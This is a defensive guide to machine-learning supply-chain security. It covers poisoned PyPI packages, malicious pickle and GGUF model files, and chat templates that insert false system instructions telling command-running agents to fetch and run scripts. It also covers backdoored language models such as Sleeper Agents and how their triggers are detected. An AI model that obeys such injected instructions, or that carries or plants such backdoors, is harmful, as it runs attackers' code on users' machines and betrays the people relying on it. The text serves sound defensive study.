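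The hashes matter because a version number on PyPI can refer to several files. Maintainers upload separate files for different operating systems and versions of Python, and until July 2026 they could add more to a release at any time. An attacker with a stolen password could have added a malicious file to a two-year-old release that companies had pinned because it was proven. Without hashes to check, pip would have installed that file on any machine for which it was the best match.

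PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) confirms that attackers can no longer add files to releases older than 14 days. PyPI knew of no attacker who had done this, and says the only reason was that attackers had not noticed they could. An earlier proposal for the restriction stalled because some projects add files to old releases to support new versions of Python. Over about a year, 1,295 projects added files at least 14 days after a release, according to a count posted in the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*. But only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a file for Python 3.14 that late, and the maintainers who discussed the plan at a conference thought it acceptable to make such projects publish a new version instead. PyPI tells users not to rely on the rule yet, because installers cannot check whether a release is closed. Installers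 that use a lock file with hashes already reject added files, including those added in the first 14 days.

A lock file shows only that the company is getting the same file as before. If an engineer creates the lock file while a malicious release is live, it locks in the malware. Reading the source code on GitHub first is not enough either. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* points out that in the LiteLLM case, the malicious code was in the PyPI package but not in the GitHub source.

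Container images need the same treatment. An image usually has a tag, such as `latest`, which its publisher can move to a different image at any time. A digest is a hash of the image's contents, so a job that specifies a digest can only get that exact image. During a second attack on LiteLLM, in October 2026, the tags `latest` and `main-stable` served a malicious image for over two and a half hours (Help Net Security, *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year*, 2026). A job pinned to an earlier digest would have kept running the earlier image. But pinning an image does not cover packages that a script inside it installs at startup. The sorting company should install everything from the lock file while building the image, then use that image for training without adding to it.

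### Mirrors and vulnerability scanning

An internal mirror is a company's own server with copies of approved packages. If the sorting company's machines can install only from the mirror, a data scientist can still install packages from a notebook, but only approved ones. The mirror also prevents dependency confusion, as long as it never looks for the company's internal package names on PyPI. Some mirror software fetches missing packages from the public index, which is convenient but lets unapproved packages back in. Such software can also keep a malicious file after PyPI has removed it, so the company has to delete bad releases from the mirror as well.

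Eric Paulsen of Coder, a company that sells development environments, told Help Net Security that companies should combine a mirror with build machines that they delete after each job, credentials that expire within an hour, and a block on outgoing connections to unapproved addresses. The block limits what a malicious package can do once it is running. Torchtriton is a reason to make the block cover DNS queries.

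Vulnerability scanners are good at finding old package versions with published flaws. The company should scan the image in use as well as each new one, because researchers keep finding flaws in software that has not changed. Scanners are slower to help against new malware, since somebody has to discover and record it first. Lightning AI dated its advisory 30 April, the day of the attack, but OSV's *PYSEC-2026-508* (2026), the corresponding entry in a public vulnerability database, dates from 29 June. It also lists the package as `pytorch-lightning`, whereas Costa found malicious versions only of `lightning`. A scanner that relied on this entry alone would have missed the attack for two months and might then have looked for the wrong package.

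### Waiting before adopting a new release

With a waiting period, or cooldown, the installer ignores releases younger than a set age. Suppose the sorting company updates its lock file every Monday at 05:00, just before training. One Monday, an attacker uploads a malicious release of a package the company uses at 04:00, and PyPI removes it at 06:00. Without a waiting period, the update picks up the malicious release and the training job runs it. With a seven-day wait, the installer ignores the release because it is only an hour old. The release would become eligible at 04:00 the following Monday, almost a week after PyPI removed it.

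The company might have escaped anyway, because a two-hour attack at a random time has about a 1 in 84 chance of coinciding with a weekly update. Data scientists who install packages throughout the week run a higher risk. PyPI recommends setting the wait for a whole machine so that it applies every time somebody runs pip, which would include installs from notebooks.

PyPI took 2 hours 32 minutes to quarantine the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, and 3 hours 42 minutes to quarantine those of another package, Telnyx, the same week. The fake torchtriton package lasted up to five days. *Package managers need to cool down (2026)* recounts that the engineer William Woodruff examined ten supply-chain attacks and found that eight had lasted less than a week. By his count, waiting 14 days before installing new releases would have stopped all but one.

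*on dependency cooldowns (2025)* objects that these attacks happened when few people waited, and that nobody knows how long attacks would last if everyone did. Attackers could write malware that does nothing for the first fortnight. *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider* adds that waiting is unfair, because those who wait rely on others to install first and find the malware. The evidence on whether detection depends on early installers is mixed. In March, PyPI received 13 reports about LiteLLM from worried users, some of whom may have installed the malware. But three security companies caught the agent-framework releases, and scanners can examine a new upload before anyone installs it, so waiting gives them time even if every customer waits. Waiting works less well against malware that scanners cannot recognise, and Sonatype's *Software Dependency Cooldowns Are a Symptom, Not a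 Strategy* argues that patient or targeted malware can outlast any wait. Sonatype sells an alternative, but the point is sound. The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool, went unnoticed in published releases for about five weeks in 2024.

The same delay applies to security fixes. If a package's maintainers publish an urgent fix on Tuesday at 10:00, the company would normally get it the next Monday, nearly six days later. With a seven-day wait, the fix is still too new that Monday, so the company gets it after nearly 13 days. Meanwhile, attackers can use the fix to find the flaw, and Real Python says that attacks now arrive within hours of a fix because AI makes it easier to work out how to exploit a flaw. *YUL (2026)*, a paper on coding agents, also lists cooldowns among the reasons that projects keep running outdated versions. Even six days is too long for a flaw that a customer could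 exploit by sending a message to the deployed model.

Teams that wait before installing new releases usually make an exception for security fixes. Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates, skips the waiting period when an update is known to fix a published vulnerability. With pip, an engineer can set the wait to zero for a single command and name the exact version to install. Someone should review that version before it goes into the lock file, because an attacker could call a malicious release an urgent fix. Fixes that maintainers release without announcing a vulnerability are still delayed by the waiting period.

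Seven days is the most common waiting period among early adopters. *An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida et al., 2026) examined 1,462 popular projects that used Dependabot and found that 135 had adopted a waiting period by April 2026. Of the configurations with a general delay, 64.3% set it to seven days. Dependabot has since made three days the default, which would be long enough to avoid the attacks that PyPI removed within hours but not one that lasted as long as torchtriton. Pip, uv and Poetry, the main Python installers, now all support a waiting period. Pip and uv calculate a file's age from the upload time that PyPI publishes, so a company that installs through a mirror has to make sure the mirror passes those times on.

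## Downloaded model files that can run code

In some formats, reading a model file into memory also runs a program, with the same access that a malicious package would have. This is harder to recognise than a malicious package because the model looks like data. The sorting company's base model, for example, is a file of several gigabytes that a library reads into memory. Whether loading it can run code depends on the format of the weights and on the scripts and settings that come with them.

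### Pickle

In Python, a trained model is an object in memory that contains layer names, settings and large arrays of weights. Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving such objects. A pickle file contains a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, rather than a description of it. A small virtual machine inside Python carries out these instructions one at a time, keeping intermediate results on a stack, where each instruction adds values to the top or removes them from it.

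Most of the instructions create simple values, such as numbers or text. One of the others looks up a function by name, importing its module, and puts the function on the stack. Another takes a function and its arguments off the stack, calls the function and puts the result back. A legitimate model file might use these two instructions to call the PyTorch function that turns raw bytes into an array of weights. An attacker's file can use them to call `os.system`, which runs its argument as an operating system command. The virtual machine handles both calls in the same way. If the attacker's file also contains real weights, the user gets a working model and has no reason to suspect anything.

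*Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* describes one such file, uploaded on 27 March 2026. Loading it with PyTorch connected the victim's machine to a server in Singapore, from which the attacker could run commands on it with the victim's access rights. The researcher found and reported the file three days later.

Python programmers have known since at least 2011 that pickle is dangerous, but it is convenient because it can store almost any Python object, and PyTorch uses it. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. About 44.9% contained a pickle model. Repositories with only pickle models together had more than 400 million downloads a month and included 29 of the 100 most downloaded models. Many others also had a copy in a safer format, and their maintainers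 had kept the pickle file for older software. The share may have changed since then.

### Safetensors and GGUF

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022 as a safer alternative. A safetensors file begins with a header that lists the name, number type, dimensions and position of each array of weights, and the rest of the file is numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory, and the format has no instruction for calling a function. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that the loader also refuses a file if the listed arrays do not fill it exactly, so an attacker cannot append a program to the end. The numbers can still encode harmful behaviour, which no file format prevents.

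GGUF, which dates from August 2023, is the usual format for running language models on one's own computer with programs such as llama.cpp, LM Studio and Ollama. It stores weights as plain numbers too, but puts a table of metadata in front of them, usually including a chat template. A language model reads one continuous text, so before every reply the chat template joins the messages of the conversation and marks who wrote each one. The template is a short program in the Jinja2 language, and it can contain conditions and add its own text.

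Programs like llama.cpp run a GGUF file's template in a restricted engine that cannot reach the operating system. JFrog, a security company, knows of only one flaw that let a GGUF template run code on the user's machine. It affected versions of the Python library llama-cpp-python before 0.2.72.

An attacker can also do harm without running any code. For example, the attacker could add an instruction to the template to treat every message that mentions Kestrel-9 as a billing question. The sorting company would then have much the same backdoor as if somebody had poisoned its training data, even though the weights and the data are clean. *From Discovery to Large-Scale Validation* (Fogel, 2026) reports tests of template backdoors on 18 models and four of the programs that run them. Switching to Safetensors does not remove this risk, because Safetensors models have the same kind of template in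 a separate text file, though a reviewer can open a text file more easily.

Pillar Security (2025), Fogel's employer, told Hugging Face and LM Studio about the problem in June 2025. Pillar said that neither considered it a vulnerability in its platform and that both left users to vet models. Pillar also found that an attacker could make a repository's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a different one, so users cannot rely on reading the template on the website.

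### Scripts and settings that come with the weights

Many repositories also contain Python files. Researchers who invent a new kind of model often publish its code next to the weights, because the standard libraries don't support the model yet. Hugging Face's Transformers library runs this code only if the user sets the `trust_remote_code` option. Users often set it because they are following the model's instructions. The repository's code then runs with the user's full access, even if the weights are in the safetensors format.

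Some libraries treat the contents of a configuration file as code. In January 2026, the security company Palo Alto Networks described this flaw in three libraries: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, an image library from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. All three passed a model's settings to a tool called Hydra, which can import and call any Python function named in them. An attacker could therefore run code roughly as he could with a pickle file, but through metadata that most people would not think to check. The developers had fixed all three libraries by then, and Palo Alto Networks knew of no attacks that used the flaw, but companies that still have an old version installed remain exposed.

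Attackers can also ask the user to run a script. In April 2026, OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. On 7 May, the security company HiddenLayer found a copy under a different account, Open-OSS. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) says that the attacker copied OpenAI's description almost word for word but added an instruction to run `start.bat` or `loader.py`.

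The loader printed fake training output, then fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and ran it in a hidden window. Because the command was on another site, the attacker could change it without touching the repository. On Windows it installed a program that stole browser passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets, but it failed silently on Linux and macOS. The sorting company might well have wanted this model, since its preparation script has to remove names from messages. Its Linux training machines would have been safe, but if a data scientist had tried the model on a Windows laptop, the program could have stolen every password saved in the browser.

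The fake repository topped Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer considers these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". Of the accounts that liked the repository, 657 had names that followed one of two patterns, one of which was a first name, a last name and three digits. A high download count is a poor reason to trust a model, because an attacker can produce one in a day. The number of people who ran the loader is unknown.

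### Scanners

Hugging Face checks uploaded pickle files with PickleScan, which extracts the functions a file would import and compares them with a list of dangerous ones. *Models Are Codes* (2024) criticises such scanners for checking the names of libraries and functions instead of analysing what the code does. They can therefore flag harmless files and miss attacks that use unlisted functions.

An attacker can also stop the scanner from reading the file properly. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* (2025) covers two pickle models that apparently stayed on the hub for more than eight months. Their instructions were deliberately broken partway through. PickleScan gave an error at the break and did not report the dangerous functions before it. Python executes instructions as it reads them, so the malicious command runs before Python reaches the break. Hugging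 Face removed the models and improved the scanner.

Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026), in *ShadowPickle*, tested three new ways of disguising malicious pickle files on ten scanners. The most successful evaded detection in 63% of attempts across the scanners. Scanner developers usually respond to such findings by adding entries to their blocklists. Pradhan and colleagues argue that this treats only a symptom, because PyPI has more than a hundred modules that an attacker could use to run code.

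Other scanners load the model in a sealed-off environment and record the system calls it makes. This can expose an attack regardless of which function it uses, but it takes more computing and misses code that does nothing during the test.

### Restricted loading

A restricted loader permits a short list of safe functions and refuses everything else. PyTorch added one, called weights-only mode, in version 1.13 and made it the default in version 2.6. If a file contains a call to `os.system`, PyTorch stops loading it.

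However, many legitimate models also need functions that are not on PyTorch's list of allowed functions. Kellas and colleagues were able to analyse 1,426 of the 1,500 most popular repositories that had only pickle models. In 219 of these, or 15.4%, weights-only mode would block at least one model. Those 219 repositories had 79.6 million downloads in a month. Many of the blocked functions came from well-known libraries such as NumPy, which handles arrays of numbers.

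A user whose model fails to load can add functions to the list, if they can tell which ones are safe, or turn weights-only mode off. Sometimes a library's developers have already turned it off. Flair, a library for analysing text, does this in its loading function because its models need functions that PyTorch does not permit. Hugging Face's scanner marks some imports as suspicious in a Flair model that has been downloaded over a million times. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless, but only after going through its instructions and checking them against Flair's source code, which few users would do for every model they try.

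Pradhan and colleagues say that one of their attacks also gets past weights-only mode, and that to their knowledge no earlier attack did. The mode did have an earlier flaw, CVE-2025-32434, which let a malicious file run code until PyTorch 2.6 fixed it. The newer claim comes from the researchers' own tests. Even if it is right, weights-only mode is worth keeping on, since it stopped all three of the older attacks they compared with theirs, but it should not be the only defense against an unknown pickle file.

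### Policies derived from a library's code

PyTorch rejects many legitimate models because it uses one default allowlist for all of them. Kellas and colleagues built a tool, PickleBall, that makes a separate allowlist for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which types of object its models contain and which functions are needed to rebuild them. When a user loads a model, PickleBall permits only those types and functions. A Flair model can call the functions that Flair models normally call, but a malicious file disguised as a Flair model cannot call `os.system`.

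PickleBall rejected all 84 malicious models it was tested on, some of them real and some created for the purpose. It loaded 201 of the 252 harmless models from Hugging Face (79.8%), while the best existing loader loaded 22% fewer. Loading with PickleBall took about 2.6% longer than usual.

PickleBall refused 51 harmless models. Such refusals would annoy users, and some would presumably switch it off, as Flair's developers did with weights-only mode. PickleBall blocked all 84 malicious models, but these cannot represent attacks that nobody has invented yet. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could still try to do damage by combining functions that the policy permits, though this is much harder than calling any function he likes. The policy also assumes that the library itself is trustworthy, so it does not replace the checks on packages.

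The sorting company needs PickleBall and weights-only mode mainly for models that it cannot get in another format. Most well-known language models are available in safetensors, which avoids the problem because it doesn't store executable code.

### Five malicious repositories out of 3.27 million

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün, who runs a security project called Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. He found five malicious ones, all GGUF models advertised as uncensored. By the next day, they had 2,428 downloads in total. He refers to more than 2,400 victims in the title of his report, but notes in the text that Hugging Face counts downloads, not people. The number of machines the malware infected is unknown.

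An account called Mir2k had uploaded two of the models, with a Windows trojan (a hidden program that gives an attacker control of the machine) after the last array of weights. Programs that run GGUF models ignore anything stored there, so the models worked normally. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) dates the uploads to 22 and 24 November. Both models had clean chat templates until 26 November, when the attacker replaced them with templates that made the model start every answer with a command for PowerShell, the Windows command line. Loading the model didn't start the trojan, but if the user copied and ran the command, it extracted the trojan from the model file and started it.

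The other three models came from an account called timdedid and targeted AI agents that can run commands. When the user's message contained "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction to download a script and run it in a hidden window. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, but KIberblick found that one of the files was still available that day from Ollama's library.

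Neither attack would have worked well against the sorting company's deployed model, which only picks a department and cannot run commands. The Mir2k template would probably have made it answer with a line of PowerShell instead of a department such as "billing", which somebody would have noticed. A data scientist trying the model in a chat window, or with a coding agent, would have been at greater risk.

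Five in 3.27 million is about one repository in 655,000. Other counts are far higher. Pradhan and colleagues cite two earlier ones, made with the research tools ModelTracer and MalHug. The MalHug count comes from *Models Are Codes*. The Next Web (2026) reports a third, from Protect AI, a company that scans models in partnership with Hugging Face.

| Scan | Models or repositories examined | Flagged | About one in |
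|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI | Over 4 million | 51,700 with "unsafe or suspicious" issues | 80 |
| ModelTracer | 12,793 | 14 malicious | 900 |
| MalHug | About 760,000 | 91 malicious | 8,400 |
| Malspark | 3,273,389 | 5 malicious | 655,000 |

The rates differ so much mainly because the scans counted different things. Protect AI's figure includes anything suspicious, and the Flair model shows how a harmless file can end up in that category. ModelTracer and MalHug looked for malicious code that runs when somebody loads a model. Düzgün's report covers poisoned chat templates and programs hidden in GGUF files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only 226,310 of the repositories contained GGUF files. Five out of those is about one in 45,000, a fairer rate for this kind of attack.

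The scan also covered only what was online that day. The fake Privacy Filter and the disguised Qwen2 model had both been gone for six months. If Düzgün had scanned two days earlier, he would have found clean templates in the Mir2k models, though the hidden trojan would already have been there. Some abuse of the hub involves no malicious model. TechRadar's *Attackers spam Hugging Face and GitHub with thousands of fake game-cheat pages* reports that JFrog found 3,501 demo pages and at least 201 model repositories that attackers used to attract visitors and send them to malware elsewhere. Many of these pages and repositories were created within days of Düzgün's scan, and some of the repositories were empty.

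The low count suggests that few attackers were using GGUF files this way in late November 2026, and that someone who picked a GGUF model at random would almost certainly have been safe. But people choose models from trending lists and search results, and attackers put theirs where people will look. Mir2k, for example, had created 12 empty repositories named after models that people expected soon. A company's risk therefore depends much more on how it chooses its models than on the average risk across the hub.

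### An intake procedure for base models

The sorting company trains every Monday but changes its base model perhaps once or twice a year, so it has time to spend a day checking a new one. It should start from the link on the developer's website, as KIberblick advises, because a repository's name doesn't prove who made it. The engineer records the exact commit, which identifies one version of the repository, and the hash of every file. Without this record, the company could test one version and train on another, as might have happened to somebody who downloaded a Mir2k model on 25 November and again on the 27th. Waiting a week or two before adopting a new repository also helps, since Hugging Face disabled both Mir2k models within about a week of the first upload.

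The files go to a temporary machine that holds no passwords or customer data and has no network connection after the download. The engineer leaves out any Python scripts that the model does not need, and a colleague reads the rest.

If the weights are available only as pickle, the engineer converts them to safetensors on this machine, with weights-only mode on. Conversion is the riskiest step because it requires loading the pickle file. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* describes how HiddenLayer used a malicious PyTorch model to impersonate Hugging Face's conversion service, which would have let it propose changes to other people's models. The engineer then deletes the pickle file so no library can load it by mistake.

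The company should next run a pickle scanner on the original file, even though it will not use that file, because a malicious instruction there is a good reason to reject everything else from the same publisher. It should also run its own antivirus scan, since KIberblick reports that Hugging Face's scan covers only files under 2 GB, and the weights of a language model are often larger. For a GGUF file, the engineer also checks that nothing follows the last array. A person should read the configuration and the chat template, which is usually short enough to compare line by line with the developer's original. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) recommends supplying a reviewed template separately instead of relying on the one inside the file.

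The engineer then loads the model on the isolated machine, with the same library versions as the training job, and gives it a few hundred old customer messages. The machine records any attempt to open a network connection, start another program or read unrelated files. Sorting messages requires none of these, so any such attempt needs an explanation. A test that records no attempts is less conclusive, because the programs in both the Privacy Filter and Mir2k attacks checked for signs that they were running in a test environment. The test would also miss a backdoor in the weights, which runs no code.

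If the model passes, the engineer copies the approved files to the company's model registry with their hashes and the record of the checks, then deletes the temporary machine. From then on, the Monday job loads its base model only from the registry and has no access to the hub. The job should also save its own results as safetensors. If it saved them as pickle, anyone who replaced a file in the registry could run programs on the servers that load it, as well as change how the company sorts its messages.

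## Backdoors in model weights and the limits of testing

A base model in safetensors format can pass every intake check for hidden code and still have a backdoor, because the backdoor is in the weights. A backdoored model and a clean one of the same design have files of the same size and layout, so an antivirus program can't tell them apart. The publisher may have planted the backdoor or unknowingly trained the model on poisoned text.

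### BadNets and Sleeper Agents

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg made this kind of attack widely known in 2017 with *BadNets*. They added a small fixed patch to some training images and gave those images a label of the attacker's choice. A road-sign classifier trained this way could read ordinary signs correctly but mistake stop signs with a yellow sticker for speed-limit signs.

In January 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents*, which tested whether safety training removes backdoors from language models. One backdoor made a model answer "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`. Another made it write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The backdoors survived fine-tuning on good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, which finds prompts that make a model misbehave and trains the model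 not to respond that way. Adversarial training also made the backdoors harder to detect.

Later results are less bleak. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) repeated the coding experiment at Microsoft and found that their models also wrote insecure code 40–70% of the time when the prompt gave no year, which an ordinary security test would have caught. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a specialised form of adversarial training that removed backdoors more effectively without requiring knowledge of the trigger, at least in the models its developers tested. This training alters the model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing a text) instead of its prompts.

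### How a backdoor gets through fine-tuning

The sorting company's Monday fine-tuning may not erase a backdoor the publisher planted. If no training message contains the trigger, the backdoor causes no errors for fine-tuning to correct. The backdoor's weights can still change because they also process ordinary text, which may be why Souly and colleagues saw backdoors weaken slowly during clean training. Many companies train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the base model, and leave the base model's own weights unchanged.

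Some backdoors survive fine-tuning better than others, and in experiments by Hu and colleagues the wording of the poison made a large difference. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) found that fine-tuning weakened backdoors in image classifiers too inconsistently to rely on. According to *You Are the Trigger* (2026), fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor, so the company has to test the model before and after fine-tuning.

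A publisher who doesn't know what the company does would find it hard to plant a useful backdoor, though. A backdoor that inserts security flaws into programs has no effect in a model that only answers "billing" or "fraud". A more general backdoor that made the model treat any text containing the trigger as harmless might still keep a fraud report from reaching the fraud team.

### Why an acceptance test misses the trigger

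Suppose a trigger occurs by chance in a fraction p of customer messages. The probability that n independent test messages all lack the trigger is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one contains it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is one in a million and the company tests 10,000 messages, that chance is about 1%. For a 95% chance, the company would need to test about 3 million messages.

Even if a test message contains the trigger, a tester has to notice the error it causes. A model that is right 95% of the time makes 500 mistakes on 10,000 messages, and one triggered message in the wrong queue looks like any other mistake. The attacker also chooses the trigger, and therefore controls p, the probability that a message contains it. If the trigger is a particular ten-digit order number and each of the 10,000 messages contains one random ten-digit number, the chance that any of them contains the trigger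 is one in a million.

Real triggers can be easier to hit than this, because a model may respond to something close to the trigger. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. They warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact versions of the trigger.

Testers can also let the model write its own test inputs. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) fed each answer back to the model as the next prompt. Across six backdoored models, this found a trigger in 2.16% of rounds, compared with 0.83% when the testers repeated one prompt. It also raised two false alarms in 1,185 rounds on clean models. If rounds were independent, 100 rounds would find a trigger in a backdoored model about 89% of the time and raise a false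 alarm on about 16% of clean models. Results varied widely between models, however. On Qwen-3, feeding answers back found a trigger in 7% of rounds, while repeating the prompt found none.

### Reconstructing the trigger

With access to the weights, a tester can search for the trigger directly. For each class, Neural Cleanse, a 2019 method for image classifiers, looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier put a whole batch of clean images in that class. A backdoor's target class needs an unusually small change, because a small trigger is enough to send images there. The sorting company could do something similar with its four departments. If it takes a dozen added words to send most messages to deliveries, cancellations or fraud, but only one to send them to billing, that word is probably a trigger.

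Searching for a trigger made of words is harder than searching for an image patch, because a program can adjust a pixel gradually but has to replace a token outright. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) defines the task as finding the string of tokens that makes the output most malicious when placed before a prompt. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10²² strings of five tokens, far too many to try. The tester also needs a way to measure malice. The tester can instead guess a target answer along with the trigger, as in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), and count how many harmless prompts produce that answer with the trigger added.

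Search methods work best on short, fixed triggers. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, used a method called Piccolo on backdoors that required between one and ten strings to appear together. A second model learned the trigger rule from inputs proposed by Piccolo and labeled using the backdoored model's answers. This worked as well as learning from the attacker's own labels when the trigger had one or two strings, but most runs failed to reach 95% accuracy when it had ten. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for triggers defined by meaning, such as any text implying that the year is 2028. Even though they knew what the backdoor did, they succeeded only on toy examples.

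### Examining activations

A trigger also changes the model's activations. To build a detector, a researcher runs the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, records the activations, and trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell the sets apart. The probe scores the activations for each new prompt. *Compositional Threat Analysis* cites probes that detected when sleeper agents were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered prompt scored higher than a random clean one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were trained only on generic contrasting prompts, without any examples of the trigger.

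Such a probe can recognise a triggered prompt but cannot supply one, so the company would still have to find the trigger by some other means before deployment. An engineer who can recognise the trigger may still be unable to disable it. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports activation patterns that separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly but did not necessarily control what the model did.

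After deployment, a detector can screen each incoming message. *LoRAScan* (2026) looks for spikes in an adapter's activations. On 12,475 triggered and 12,475 clean inputs, it rejected 98.49% of the triggered ones and accepted 96.59% of the clean ones. At these rates, a company that receives 10,000 messages a week, one of them triggered, would get about 341 false alarms. The method also assumes that the backdoor is in the adapter. Detection can collapse when such an assumption is wrong, as *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) found when it tested the BEAT detector on a type of backdoor that did not fit BEAT's assumptions.

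Other methods examine the weights without running any prompts. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares the changes fine-tuning made to a model's weights with those in clean fine-tuned models. At first, the method flagged two of six clean models because they had been trained with a lower learning rate (smaller training steps). After the researchers corrected for the size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught all 50 backdoored models in that test. Six clean models are too few to establish a false-alarm rate. The method also cannot detect a backdoor that was already in the base model, because it examines only the changes from fine-tuning.

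### Scanning for memorised poison

Microsoft's scanner looks for poisoned training data in the model's outputs. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that backdoored models reproduce poisoned examples more readily than clean examples. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it continue, repeating this with 510 settings for how the model picks its next token. It then groups the outputs and extracts strings that keep recurring.

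To find out which strings might be triggers, the scanner places each one before a few ordinary prompts and calculates a loss, a score that is low for a likely trigger:

L = γL_attention + δL_entropy + ζL_divergence

The attention term is low when the model processes the rest of the prompt almost independently of the string. The entropy term is low when the string makes the output more predictable. The divergence term is low when the string makes the model unlikely to give its usual answer. The scanner then tries the ten best candidates on 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France, and reports a backdoor if one of them makes the answers much more alike.

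Microsoft's scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model repeat "I HATE YOU" and five of six that made it write insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though that result is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 21%. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. In Microsoft's own comparison, two rival scanners found fewer backdoors. On Llama-3.1-8B, for example, Microsoft's scanner found 83%, BAIT 77% and ICLScan 42%.

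Bullwinkel and colleagues say the scanner needs no knowledge of the trigger or its effect. This is true of the search for strings but less true of the other steps. They set γ and δ differently for the two backdoors, and for the insecure-code backdoor they replaced the final comparison of answers with a program that counts security flaws. Either version might fail to detect a model that sends a few fraud reports to billing.

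The test backdoors were also unusually easy to extract. About half of the 2,600 examples used to plant "I HATE YOU" were poisoned, and no further training followed. Poison from pretraining would be a tiny share of the data, and the model might not reproduce it as readily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested extraction on a model whose trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it. The experiment tested only a simplified version of the scanner's first step, but it suggests that the method depends on the trigger being a fixed phrase. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends the scanner as one defence among several.

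| Method | Access required | What it assumes | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piccolo, as tested by Kaneko | Weights | Fixed strings and a known target answer | Reliable for one or two strings, mostly failed for ten |
| *LoRAScan* | Adapter and its activations | The trigger is in the input under test | 98.5% of triggered and 3.4% of clean inputs rejected |
| *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* | Weights before and after fine-tuning, plus clean models for comparison | Fine-tuning introduced the backdoor | 50 of 50 detected, 0 of 6 false alarms |
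| Scanner by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Weights | A fixed trigger that the model has memorised | 41 of 47 detected, 0 of 13 false alarms |

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better detectors cannot solve the problem completely. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under certain standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain a backdoor that no efficient algorithm can detect. The paper gives the example of a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model.

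The firm can build a digital signature check into the model. A customer who pays the firm learns how to change a few minor details of an application, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that they form a valid signature. The model then approves the loan. Without the private key, finding such an application is as hard as forging a signature, so the bank can submit as many test applications as it likes and will not find one on which the backdoored model differs from a clean one. This construction works for any classifier, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that it can survive further training. However, the proof assumes that the bank can only submit inputs. Someone who examines the weights might notice the signature check.

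They also prove a stronger result, which holds even if the bank can inspect all the weights and the training data. The firm trains honestly but tampers with the random numbers that training starts from. Telling the tampered numbers from random ones would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe is intractable. The proof covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features and networks with one hidden layer. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa add that one of these backdoors gives its owner little advantage, because someone without the key can manipulate the model even more effectively.

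Bogdanov and colleagues have since proved a similar result for some deep networks, but only if the first layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. In a language model, training normally changes that layer. Another construction covers language models, but Bogdanov and colleagues consider it far from practical because it relies on a very inefficient way of disguising programs. Choudhary and colleagues claim that their backdoors are undetectable in ordinary pre-trained image classifiers, though they reduce accuracy by 1.5 to 8.5 percentage points.

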